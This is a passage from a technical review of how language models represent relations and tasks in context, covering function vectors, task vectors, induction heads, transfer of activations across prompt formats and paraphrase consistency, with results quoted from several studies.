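| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The function vector nearly restores full performance on shuffled prompts, but GPT-J's accuracy with the same vectors is 33 points lower on zero-shot prompts. The shuffled demonstrations must therefore contribute something that the vector lacks. This may be because the second step of the procedure selects heads for their ability to supply what a shuffled prompt is missing. A head that conveys only "answer with the name of a city" would help little on such a prompt, because the demonstrations already make that clear.

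Accuracy also varies widely across the six tasks in that average. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with a function vector was 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses.

Some function vectors can be combined by addition. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first country, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues built a vector for the capital of the last country from the other three:

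v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

With this vector, GPT-J produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from the task directly and 32% for ten ordinary demonstrations. This suggests that GPT-J represents the choice of country partly separately from the operation it applies to that country. The method worked much worse on other tasks. When the task was to translate the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, compared with 16% for the directly extracted one.

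### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal with a simpler method that doesn't rank individual heads. Their prompts separate subject and object with an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The task vector is the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer L.

At that point, the hidden state may already contain information about corn, or even the answer, so the team used a dummy query, such as "Plum", to extract the vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations and replaced the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved vector. The later layers could still read "Corn" from its own position, but could get the task only from the inserted vector.

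A task vector contains the model's full hidden state at one position, while a function vector contains only the contributions of selected attention heads. A task vector can also come from a single prompt instead of an average over many. It replaces the existing hidden state, whereas a function vector is added to it.

Across seven models, including GPT-J and versions of LLaMA and Pythia, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of few-shot accuracy. Without demonstrations or a task vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The best layer was in the middle of the model, as one would expect if the state has to be late enough to contain the task but early enough not to contain the answer for the dummy. This location also agrees with Variengien and Winsor's finding that the final position first represents a request and later layers apply it to the subject.

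In ordinary few-shot prompts, the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. To see whether they do, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the task vector for another. With demonstrations that turned verbs into the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With demonstrations of the next letter of the alphabet and a vector for capital letters, its output matched the vector's task 77% of the time. So the later layers relied mainly on the vector in these cases, though the team tested only three pairs of tasks, none involving facts.

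Task vectors also vary with the prompt they come from. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA 7B, 50 vectors from different prompts for the same task formed a distinct cluster. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, found that zero-shot accuracy changed considerably with the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors in the same cluster can therefore differ in how well they work. Li, Liu and colleagues got more stable and more accurate results by averaging attention outputs from the early layers at the separator after every demonstration, not just the last.

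### Is the vector just a word offset?

Function vectors would be less surprising if they were the offsets used in word analogies. Adding the capitals vector to any country's vector would then give its capital, and the model would need no further procedure to find the answer.

#### The antonym argument

Antonyms are the clearest counterexample to the idea that a relation is a constant offset, because the relation runs both ways. As with word analogies, no single offset v can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", since v would have to be zero.

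A model doesn't have to hit the vector for "small" exactly, of course. It would be enough to land closer to "small" than to "big". But the argument survives this weaker requirement. Let d = small − big, and let v·d be the dot product, which measures how far v points in the direction of d. Then

big + v is closer to small than to big only if v·d > |d|²/2

small + v is closer to big than to small only if v·d < −|d|²/2

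No v can satisfy both conditions. If small is ten units to the right of big on a line, the first step has to go more than five units to the right and the second more than five to the left.

Todd and colleagues add the same vector for all antonyms at layer 9 of GPT-J, and another 19 layers process the result. If GPT-J then produces antonyms in both directions, those later layers must respond differently to "big" and "small". They conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure in the later layers rather than performing the mapping itself.

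GPT-J's accuracy of 48.2% on antonyms isn't quite enough to establish this. An offset that moved every word towards its smaller or more negative partner would work for "big" and "happy" but not for "small" and "sad", so it could score up to 50% on a list with equal numbers of each kind. Some other results are higher. The same function vector reached 67.7% in one natural-sentence template, and Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, report 73% for a task vector in Llama-7B. A more direct test would be to check whether the same vector works in both directions for each antonym pair.

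Even if the operation isn't a constant offset, it could still be simple. If big were at +1 on some scale and small at −1, multiplying by −1 would turn each into the other. Dong and colleagues suggest that antonyms may work roughly like this. Multiplication by −1 is linear, so the antonym argument is compatible with the kind of affine map that Hernandez and colleagues studied.

#### One-way relations

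The argument doesn't apply to capitals, plurals or past tenses. The vector that turns France into Paris, for example, doesn't also have to turn Paris into France. An exact offset is impossible when many subjects share an object, because if LeBron James + v and Michael Jordan + v both equalled basketball, the two players would have the same vector. An approximate offset could still work if it brought both players closer to basketball than to any other sport.

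In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found direct evidence that GPT2-Medium uses something like an offset to recall capitals. They gave the model a solved question about France, followed by "What is the capital of Poland?", and converted the hidden state at the last token into words after each layer. The top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19, where the feed-forward layer added an update.

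They then used this update in a prompt unrelated to capitals, which repeated a string such as "table mug free China" until the model was about to produce "China" again. When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers with the update from the Poland prompt, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries they tested, the correct capital's average rank rose from about 10th to about 3rd, and it ranked first 21.3% of the time. The success rate was 53.5% for capitalising words and 7.8% for past tenses. In GPT-J, the same method worked well for capitalising words but had a weaker effect on capital cities and past tenses. They found this mechanism only in one-to-one relations.

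The hidden states may contain more regular offsets than these figures suggest. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used Llama-2-7b's hidden states to calculate analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest word was the right one, in this case Beijing. With ordinary hidden states, this worked 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80%, about the model's own accuracy with five demonstrations, when they transformed the states with the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words rather than their spelling.

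The test is stricter than the analogy tests that Linzen criticised because the words in the question could count as the nearest word, but easier because the only candidates were the words in that task's list. Feucht and colleagues didn't insert the calculated vectors into the model, so their result shows that the offset for capitals is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it to answer.

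The function vector for capitals is probably not this offset, because the two work at different layers. Function vectors lose almost all their effect when added in the late layers, whereas an offset that converts a country into its capital should still work there. The updates that Merullo and colleagues used come from the last quarter of GPT2-Medium. More likely, the two belong to different stages. The function vector could prepare the model to name a capital, and a later feed-forward layer could then add the offset from France to Paris. One could test this by adding the function vector to a prompt and checking whether the later feed-forward outputs resemble the update from the Poland prompt.

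The function vector for capitals might also work more simply, by raising the scores of all capitals at once, while the model's knowledge of France raises the score of Paris further. This would match the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly into tokens, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built a substitute vector to reproduce only the scores of the top 100 tokens. In zero-shot prompts, the substitute reached 58.1% for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, but only 4.8% for antonyms. A list of likely objects may therefore account for much of the effect on capitals but almost none of it on antonyms. This evidence is shaky because the 58.1% had a standard deviation of 18.5 points between runs, and a substitute that matched the scores of the whole vocabulary did worse, at 29.0%.

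### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before the work on function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Miles Davis" appears early in a text and "Miles" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Miles" attends to "Davis" and raises the score of "Davis" as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads are the main source of in-context learning in transformers.

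Copying alone can't complete the list of capitals, because Paris isn't in the prompt. At the final colon, an induction head would attend to the words that followed the earlier colons, Tokyo, Rome and Nairobi, which are all wrong for France. It could still be useful if it passed on what these words have in common. The heads that supply function vectors also attend mainly to the objects of the demonstrations, so it isn't obvious that the two kinds of head are different.

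Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention the head gave, at each repeated token, to the token that had followed it the first time. To score it as a function-vector head, they measured the gain in the right answer's probability on shuffled prompts, as Todd and colleagues had done.

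In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help represent the task.

Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by leaving the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and leaving the top induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output across the tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.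 In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens, which made function-vector heads more likely to affect few-shot accuracy. They reduced this bias by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and measuring the effect of removal on 19 others, but several of the 19 were closely related to the original tasks.

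The disagreement with the earlier work comes largely from how in-context learning is defined. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the 2022 paper, removing most other attention heads seemed to increase in-context learning, which suggests that the measure is a poor substitute for few-shot accuracy. The paper proposes that the damage makes ordinary prediction worse, so the earlier text can help with more tokens.

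Induction heads may still be important during training. In saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads would still develop if induction heads could not. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have helped at first.

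### What can't a single vector carry?

A vector that works for one direction of a relation may fail when the task includes both. Dong and colleagues tested this with lists that mix a mapping and its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The right answer is "d" because the task is to switch the case of each letter. The table shows some of their results for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations.

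| Task | Task vector, one way | Task vector, reverse | Few-shot prompt, both ways | Task vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Verbs and their "-ing" forms | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

Switching case is the most informative example because the model performs it perfectly with demonstrations. With the task vector instead, it usually produces the right letter but can't determine which case to use. The French results are harder to interpret because the model did poorly on the mixed list even with all ten demonstrations.

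Dong and colleagues explain the failures by proposing that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, a single demonstration with input x and output y provides only a rank-one matrix W, which means that all its outputs lie along one line. Suppose that such a matrix has to map x to y and y back to x. Both are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Then

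x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

so c must be 1 or −1. The matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two arbitrary vectors. In the experiments, copying did survive, at 98%, and so did antonyms, which would fit if opposites have roughly opposite vectors.

The proof applies to the simplified model, and the results for Llama-7B may have a less mathematical explanation. Llama-7B could treat the mixed list as two tasks, changing to upper case and changing to lower case, and use the query to choose between them. A vector extracted with a dummy query would then contain only the choice for that dummy and be wrong for about half of the real queries. If so, the errors should depend on whether the dummy was upper or lower case, which would be easy to check. Whichever explanation is right, the limit matters little for most factual relations in the suites, since they usually run in only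 one direction.

Another limit, seen in newer models, is where in the prompt a usable vector exists. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models. Their prompts list each subject after "Q:" and each object after "A:". They extracted hidden states at several of these formatting tokens and inserted each into the matching place in a zero-shot prompt.

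The state at the colon just before the answer transferred the task well, and more demonstrations improved the transfer. The states at most other formatting tokens transferred it poorly. Simple linear classifiers could still identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from hidden states throughout the text, so information about the task was available almost everywhere, including at tokens whose states could not make the model perform it on their own. Those states may still contribute together, because the experiment only tested whether each one was sufficient alone.

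Even the colon before the answer didn't work for two tasks, in which the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at counting with more demonstrations, but with 32 demonstrations the inserted vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that one hidden state may not capture this process or be able to restart it. A vector's influence also weakened from one part to the next in tasks with several independent parts. Most relation tasks require one short answer and no running count, so they are close to the best case for a single vector.

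## Do the internal findings hold when the prompt format changes?

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vector for capitals from lists of solved pairs. People are more likely to ask a model a question, and many benchmarks give it several options to choose from. If a researcher says that the vector "also works" in those formats, this could mean any of three things:

- Copying an activation from the list format into the new format has the expected effect on the answer.
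- The activation looks the same in both formats.
- The model uses the component in the new format unaided, without anyone copying activations.

A toy model shows how one can hold without the others. Suppose the later layers output a capital whenever the first number in a two-number vector at the final position is 2 or more. When the prompt is a list of countries and capitals, one attention head outputs (2, 0), which is enough to produce a capital. The table shows three things the head might do when the prompt is a question instead. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

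| Head's output in a question | Does copying in (2, 0) produce a capital? | Do the outputs look alike? | Does the model use the head unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10) | Yes | No, cosine 0.2 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | Yes | No, cosine 0 | No |
| (2, 0), but later layers ignore it in questions | No | Yes, cosine 1 | No |

With (2, 10), the head still supplies the signal for capitals, but the large second number makes the resemblance hard to detect. With (0, 1), the head doesn't supply that signal, so the model has to find the answer another way or fail, although its later layers would still respond to the signal if an experimenter added it.

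Patching tests whether a component's activations can change the model's answers, and comparing activations tests whether they are similar across prompt formats. To test whether the model uses the component in a new format, an experimenter has to disrupt it during an ordinary run in that format and see whether the answers get worse. Most studies of prompt format have run only the first two tests.

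### Early tests with other templates

The results from 2023 suggested that the template matters little. The affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.84 to 0.87 for capitals across all four templates, and the maps still worked when the team deleted the relation words.

These tests were fairly easy because the prompts contained solved examples, which convey the relation in any template. The affine maps could also fit every template well but differ from one template to the next. The maps from few-shot prompts also worked on prompts that contained only the subject, which is better evidence that one map can serve several formats.

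Todd and colleagues tested function vectors by adding them to prompts in 20 templates other than the one the vectors came from. Accuracy was 76.2% on shuffled prompts and 40.0% on zero-shot prompts, compared with 90.8% and 57.5% for GPT-J in the original template, so the vectors kept most of their effect. They also worked in ordinary prose.

These results concern the vectors' effect and don't show whether the model would produce similar vectors by itself in the other templates. The format change was also modest, since a shuffled prompt is still a list of pairs in any template.

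### Do function vectors look the same in multiple choice?

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) changed the prompt format more. It used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories (apple and fruit), and causes and effects (rain and wet). Each relation appeared in three formats: an English list, a list in French or Spanish, and English multiple choice with four options. The study ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

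They compared activations by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For one attention head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair of prompts 1 if both have the same relation, in whatever format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

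A head scores highly if its outputs for antonyms resemble one another across all three formats and differ from its outputs for plurals. The team summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector. They built function vectors in the usual way, but ranked the heads by their average effect over all three formats.

The function vectors clustered by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though most of these pairs had different relations. The function vector for antonyms in a list was nearly at right angles to the one for antonyms in multiple choice. Concept vectors clustered by relation instead. They still kept some trace of the format, and their average similarity within a format type was 0.55.

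Concept vectors cluster partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property. The more informative result is that the heads with the largest effect on the answer lack it. The function vectors still clustered by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with the chosen word instead of its letter, so that clustering isn't only due to some formats calling for a letter and others for a word.

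The two kinds of vector also come from different heads. In every model, the two rankings had no top-five heads in common. There was more overlap further down. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

Vectors at right angles could still carry the same information about the relation. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation of "antonym" should show up in the cosine similarity, but a large difference between formats can keep the similarity low even when the vectors have a small part in common, as (2, 0) and (2, 10) do in the toy model. A better test would be to subtract each format's average vector before comparing.

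Their patching results suggest that something useful does carry over between formats. They recorded activations on prompts in one format and copied them, one head at a time, into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the largest average increase in the probability of the right answer from patching a single head in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Activations from | Copied into | Gain (percentage points) |
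|---|---|---|
| French list | English list | 41 |
| Multiple choice | English list | 23 |
| English list | French list | 22 |
| Multiple choice | French list | 12 |
| English list | Multiple choice | 2 |
| French list | Multiple choice | 1 |

An activation from a multiple-choice prompt can help the model complete a list, even though activations in the two formats look very different. Patching an activation from a list into a multiple-choice prompt hardly helps. This may be because multiple choice also requires the model to compare the options and pick a letter, and an activation from a list contains nothing about those steps. Another possibility is that no single head can do much to improve the model's answer to a multiple-choice prompt. The result of patching from one multiple-choice prompt to another would help to settle this.

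The heads with the largest effects were mostly those that already supplied the function vectors, and none was among the top five concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors are the main causal mechanism in every format. The evidence for this is weak for multiple choice, where the gains were only one or two points.

### Steering with each kind of vector

Steering a model means adding a vector to its hidden state to change what it does. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with two competing tasks, such as three antonym pairs followed by two English-French translations and a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the new word. The team then added a vector for antonyms and measured how much more likely the English antonym became.

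For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most from each vector.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French list | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

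The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet. So the function vector carried over both the relation and the language of its source prompts. In the multiple-choice case, it carried over mainly the punctuation.

The example is favourable to both kinds of vector, because the team tuned the vectors' strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across the other relations, function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost it when they didn't. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

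Function vectors from Spanish lists raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French lists, so they seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language". With concept vectors, the prompt determined the output language. For example, when the competing tasks were Spanish antonyms and Spanish-English translation, a concept vector from English antonyms made the Spanish antonym more likely.

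Concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, and patching the concept-vector heads didn't repair corrupted prompts, so these vectors may not be the model's real representation of a relation. They seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads execute it, or might be a backup that the model rarely uses. Removing the concept-vector heads in ordinary prompts, with and without the function-vector heads in place, would help distinguish these explanations.

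The seven relations also include no facts about particular countries, people or companies, so it is uncertain whether the function vector for capitals depends on the prompt format as much as the one for antonyms does.

### Transfer between eight templates

The single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including capitals, with eight templates each, on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral). The templates for capitals include "The capital of [subject] is", "capital([subject]) =" and "What is the capital of [subject]?".

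His vectors are simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. He took the average hidden state at the last token of prompts with correct demonstrations and subtracted the average for zero-shot prompts. He then added the vector from each template to zero-shot prompts in each of the other templates. This gives 8 × 7 = 56 combinations per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

#### The shared-template confound

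The study follows up his earlier one, which had only three tasks and reused some templates across tasks. Suppose capitals and antonyms both used the template "[subject] →". The vectors for both tasks would then include whatever the arrow contributes, so they might look alike for reasons unrelated to either task. A zero-shot prompt in that template also wouldn't indicate what to do with the subject. If a vector failed on such a prompt, the cause could be the task or the template.

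Nadaf therefore gave each task its own templates, almost all of which name the relation. This removes the confound but makes the test easier in another way, because the prompt already contains information that the vector would otherwise have to supply, such as that the answer should be a capital.

#### A correlation that came from pooling

The earlier study also found that the more similar two vectors for the same task were, the worse one worked in the other's template (correlation −0.572). This is strange, since one would expect similar vectors to be interchangeable.

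Pooling the tasks caused this, because two of the three had almost zero accuracy even in the template that the vector came from. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the vectors for the task that works have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 and an accuracy of 70%, while those for the two failing tasks have a similarity of about 0.9 and an accuracy of zero. The pooled results would then show high similarity going with low accuracy even though similarity makes no difference within each task, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

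Across 12 tasks, the pooled correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.20 to +0.13, depending on the model. Within single tasks, it averaged 0.007 in the base version of Llama. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. Cosine similarity therefore poorly predicts whether one vector can replace another, which fits the patching results of Opiełka and colleagues.

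#### How far the vectors transferred

The next table shows the accuracy of some of the vectors in the base version of Llama.

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tenses | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colours of objects | 35.7% | 36.5% |

Using a vector in a different template caused only small losses, except for translation. Transfer between two styles of template, such as from a question to a formal statement, was as good as transfer within one style. Vectors that did badly in other templates had usually done badly in their own.

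These figures look good because Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, and counts only tasks whose vectors reached at least 10% in their own template. For the same Llama model, he lists 4,616 cases in which two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.80 but the transferred vector scored below 40%. The model has only 672 combinations of task and templates, so this list must include many layers other than the best one. Transfer is much less reliable if one doesn't already know where to add the vector.

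The vectors might also have succeeded just by making the model give a short answer immediately, whatever the relation. For most tasks, Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the expected word appeared within the first five tokens. A base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with another question, or with a sentence that reaches "Paris" too late to count, so a vector that only prompted a short answer could raise the score considerably. Nadaf compared the vectors with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, but not with vectors from other tasks. If the vector for plurals improved accuracy on capitals nearly as much as the vector for capitals did, the effect would have little to do with the relation.

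The two studies are compatible, since Nadaf mostly changed the wording of a short English request, while the other team changed the request's language or turned it into multiple choice. They also built their vectors differently. A cautious reading is that vectors usually still work, at a suitable layer, after a change of wording, but can fail or carry unwanted features after a change of language or answer format.

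### Can a model use facts from sentences in a list of pairs?

In the studies so far, the models could do most of the tasks in every format. They learned from ordinary text, which presents the same facts in many ways, so it is hard to tell where this ability comes from. Three studies from 2026 trained small models on artificial facts, so the researchers could choose which formats the models saw.

#### Learning a format before the facts

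Jang and colleagues asked why a model that had learned capitals from sentences could complete "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:". Either it had learned the facts too weakly, or it had not learned to retrieve them from the second template. They used two-stage training to distinguish between these explanations.

In the first stage, one copy of Pythia-410M was trained on 1,000 invented capitals, written only as statements. Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained on the same 1,000 new facts, written only as statements. The table gives accuracy on the new facts, averaged over eight training runs.

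| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well, so the difference must come from the first stage. The statement-only copy still scored zero on "- Capital of X:" when the second stage of training was four times as long.

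The first stage didn't need to contain true information about capitals. Averaged over the second and third prompts in the table, accuracy was 68.1% after training on countries with the wrong capitals and 94.4% after training on currencies, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone. The model learned to respond to a form of request and could then do so for facts introduced later.

It learned something rather narrow, though. The prompt "- Capital of X:" differs from one of the five training forms only by a hyphen. Accuracy improved much less on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no two consecutive tokens with any of those forms. The end of the prompt matters most. In a version of the experiment with five relations, the statement-only copy's accuracy on capitals rose from 0.2% to 81.4% when the list prompt ended in "is" instead of a colon.

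Patching had shown that the hidden state just before the answer could switch retrieval on. Jang and colleagues found that this state needn't come from the same fact. A state from a statement about another country's capital gave 95.1% accuracy on the list prompt, and one from a statement about a currency gave 94.6%. Most of the effect came from a single direction, which they calculated by comparing prompts such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this direction raised accuracy from zero to 92.1%. The statement-only model therefore stored the facts and could retrieve them, but didn't do so in the list format without intervention.

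The state also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, the team trained a model on ordinary statements but shifted the state before each answer towards the one that a different request form produces. When tested without the shift, the model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with a random shift. The effect was less specific to the targeted shift in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where training with a random shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2% and the targeted one raised it to 99.3%.

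#### Inferring the relation from the pairs

Even the prompt "- Capital of X:" helps the model by naming the relation. Vasudeva and colleagues removed the relation name by using bare lists of subjects and attributes. Their two-layer model failed on these lists until they trained it further on lists from half of the subjects.

That further training worked about equally well with bare lists and with lists that had one to five filler tokens between each subject and its attribute. So few tokens are a poor clue to the kind of attribute, whereas the model's initial training had provided 80, so the model had to rely on the other attributes in the list. It apparently needed to learn to do this rather than learn one exact format.

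To explain the change, the team analysed a simpler model that has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, and whose training sentences each contain a word for the relation. They constructed weights by hand that let a relation head and a subject head solve the task, much like the heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B. The main difference is that this subject head lowers the score of everything that isn't an attribute of the subject, instead of raising the scores of the subject's attributes.

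A bare list has no word that states the relation, so the relation head has to attend to the objects in the solved pairs instead and raise the scores of all objects of the same kind. The subject head can keep its stored facts unchanged. In a model the team trained normally, two heads behaved much like this both before and after the training on lists. The same heads can therefore serve both formats and produce similar outputs, although the relation head attends to different words in each.

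This account also predicts when training will carry over to new subjects. The relation head can raise an object's score only if it has learned what kind of object it is. In the team's experiments, accuracy on new subjects rose with the number of different objects in the training lists, even when the number of subjects stayed the same. Capitals should therefore be harder than sports, because a few athletes can cover every sport, but leaving a country out of the lists usually leaves out its capital too.

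#### Relations that share their objects

Huang and colleagues point out that the relations in that study have separate sets of answers, so a single object is enough to identify the relation. Their task lets relations share answers. In one example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. Given "Jack: Boston, Alice: New York, Bob:", a model should produce Bob's birthplace.

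A model that only adds up the four words can't find the relation, because the same people and cities appear under both "born in" and "worked in". It has to track which city goes with which person. The team studied this in a model with one attention head and a feed-forward layer. They built the layer to store the facts, so given any two parts of a triple, it returns the third.

Let v(Jack) be the attention weight on Jack, and so on. The layer squares its inputs, so apart from terms that are the same for both relations, the scores are

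score(born in) = (v(Jack) + v(Boston))² + (v(Alice) + v(New York))²

score(worked in) = (v(Jack) + v(New York))² + (v(Alice) + v(Boston))²

Subtracting the second from the first gives

2 × (v(Jack) − v(Alice)) × (v(Boston) − v(New York))

If the model attends equally to all four words, the difference is zero and it can't select a relation. If it puts 0.4 on each of Jack and Boston and 0.1 on each of Alice and New York, the difference is 0.18 in favour of "born in". The model therefore has to put more weight on one pair than the other, and equal weight on the two words within each pair. Huang and colleagues proved that training leads to this pattern in a small case with three subjects. They also saw it in experiments with three solved pairs, and with a feed-forward layer that had learned its facts instead of having them built in.

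Training on eight lists was often enough for the model to identify the relation with high accuracy, and it then always found the right answer. The number of lists the proof requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts.

The model had substantial help because its training data included the hidden relation as a target to produce before the answer. Without that target, this restricted model can't exceed an accuracy of one third. Vasudeva and colleagues didn't name the relation in the bare lists they trained on, but no two of their relations shared an answer. Neither study shows that a model can learn from answers alone to distinguish two relations with the same possible objects, such as birthplace and place of work.

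## How much do wording and choice of examples change the answers?

Researchers usually sum up a model's answers to a list of pairs by accuracy, the share of subjects for which it gives the correct object. If two templates lead to the same accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the wording makes no difference. But the model may succeed on different subjects each time, as in this made-up example with ten countries:

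| Countries | "The capital of [subject] is" | "[subject]'s capital is" |
|---|---|---|
| France, Japan, Italy, Kenya | Right | Right |
| Peru, Egypt, Spain | Right | Wrong |
| Ghana, Nepal, Chile | Wrong | Right |

Accuracy is 70% with each template, but consistency, the share of subjects for which the model gives the same answer with both, is only 40%. With more than two templates, consistency is the average over all pairs of templates. Consistency does not measure correctness, so a model that answers "Bogotá" for Peru's capital with both templates counts as consistent on Peru.

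A model can have the same accuracy with two templates and still give different answers for many subjects. If its accuracy is a with each template, and it is right with both for a share b of the subjects, then it is right with exactly one of them for a share 2(a − b). At an accuracy of 70%, b can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the share of subjects it gets right with only one template can be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

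### Paraphrases

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and its relatives on ParaRel in 2021 and found poor consistency in every model and large differences between relations. Newer models also answer inconsistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 models and four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy typically changed only modestly between paraphrases, but the models often switched between right and wrong on individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

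The models often got a question right in at least one wording, which the study takes as a sign that they had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such cases similarly but more cautiously. The inference is reasonable for capitals, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It is weaker for the athletes in the LRE suite, who play only five sports between them. A model that guessed one of the five at random for each of five paraphrases would be right at least once for about 67% of the athletes (1 − 0.8⁵).

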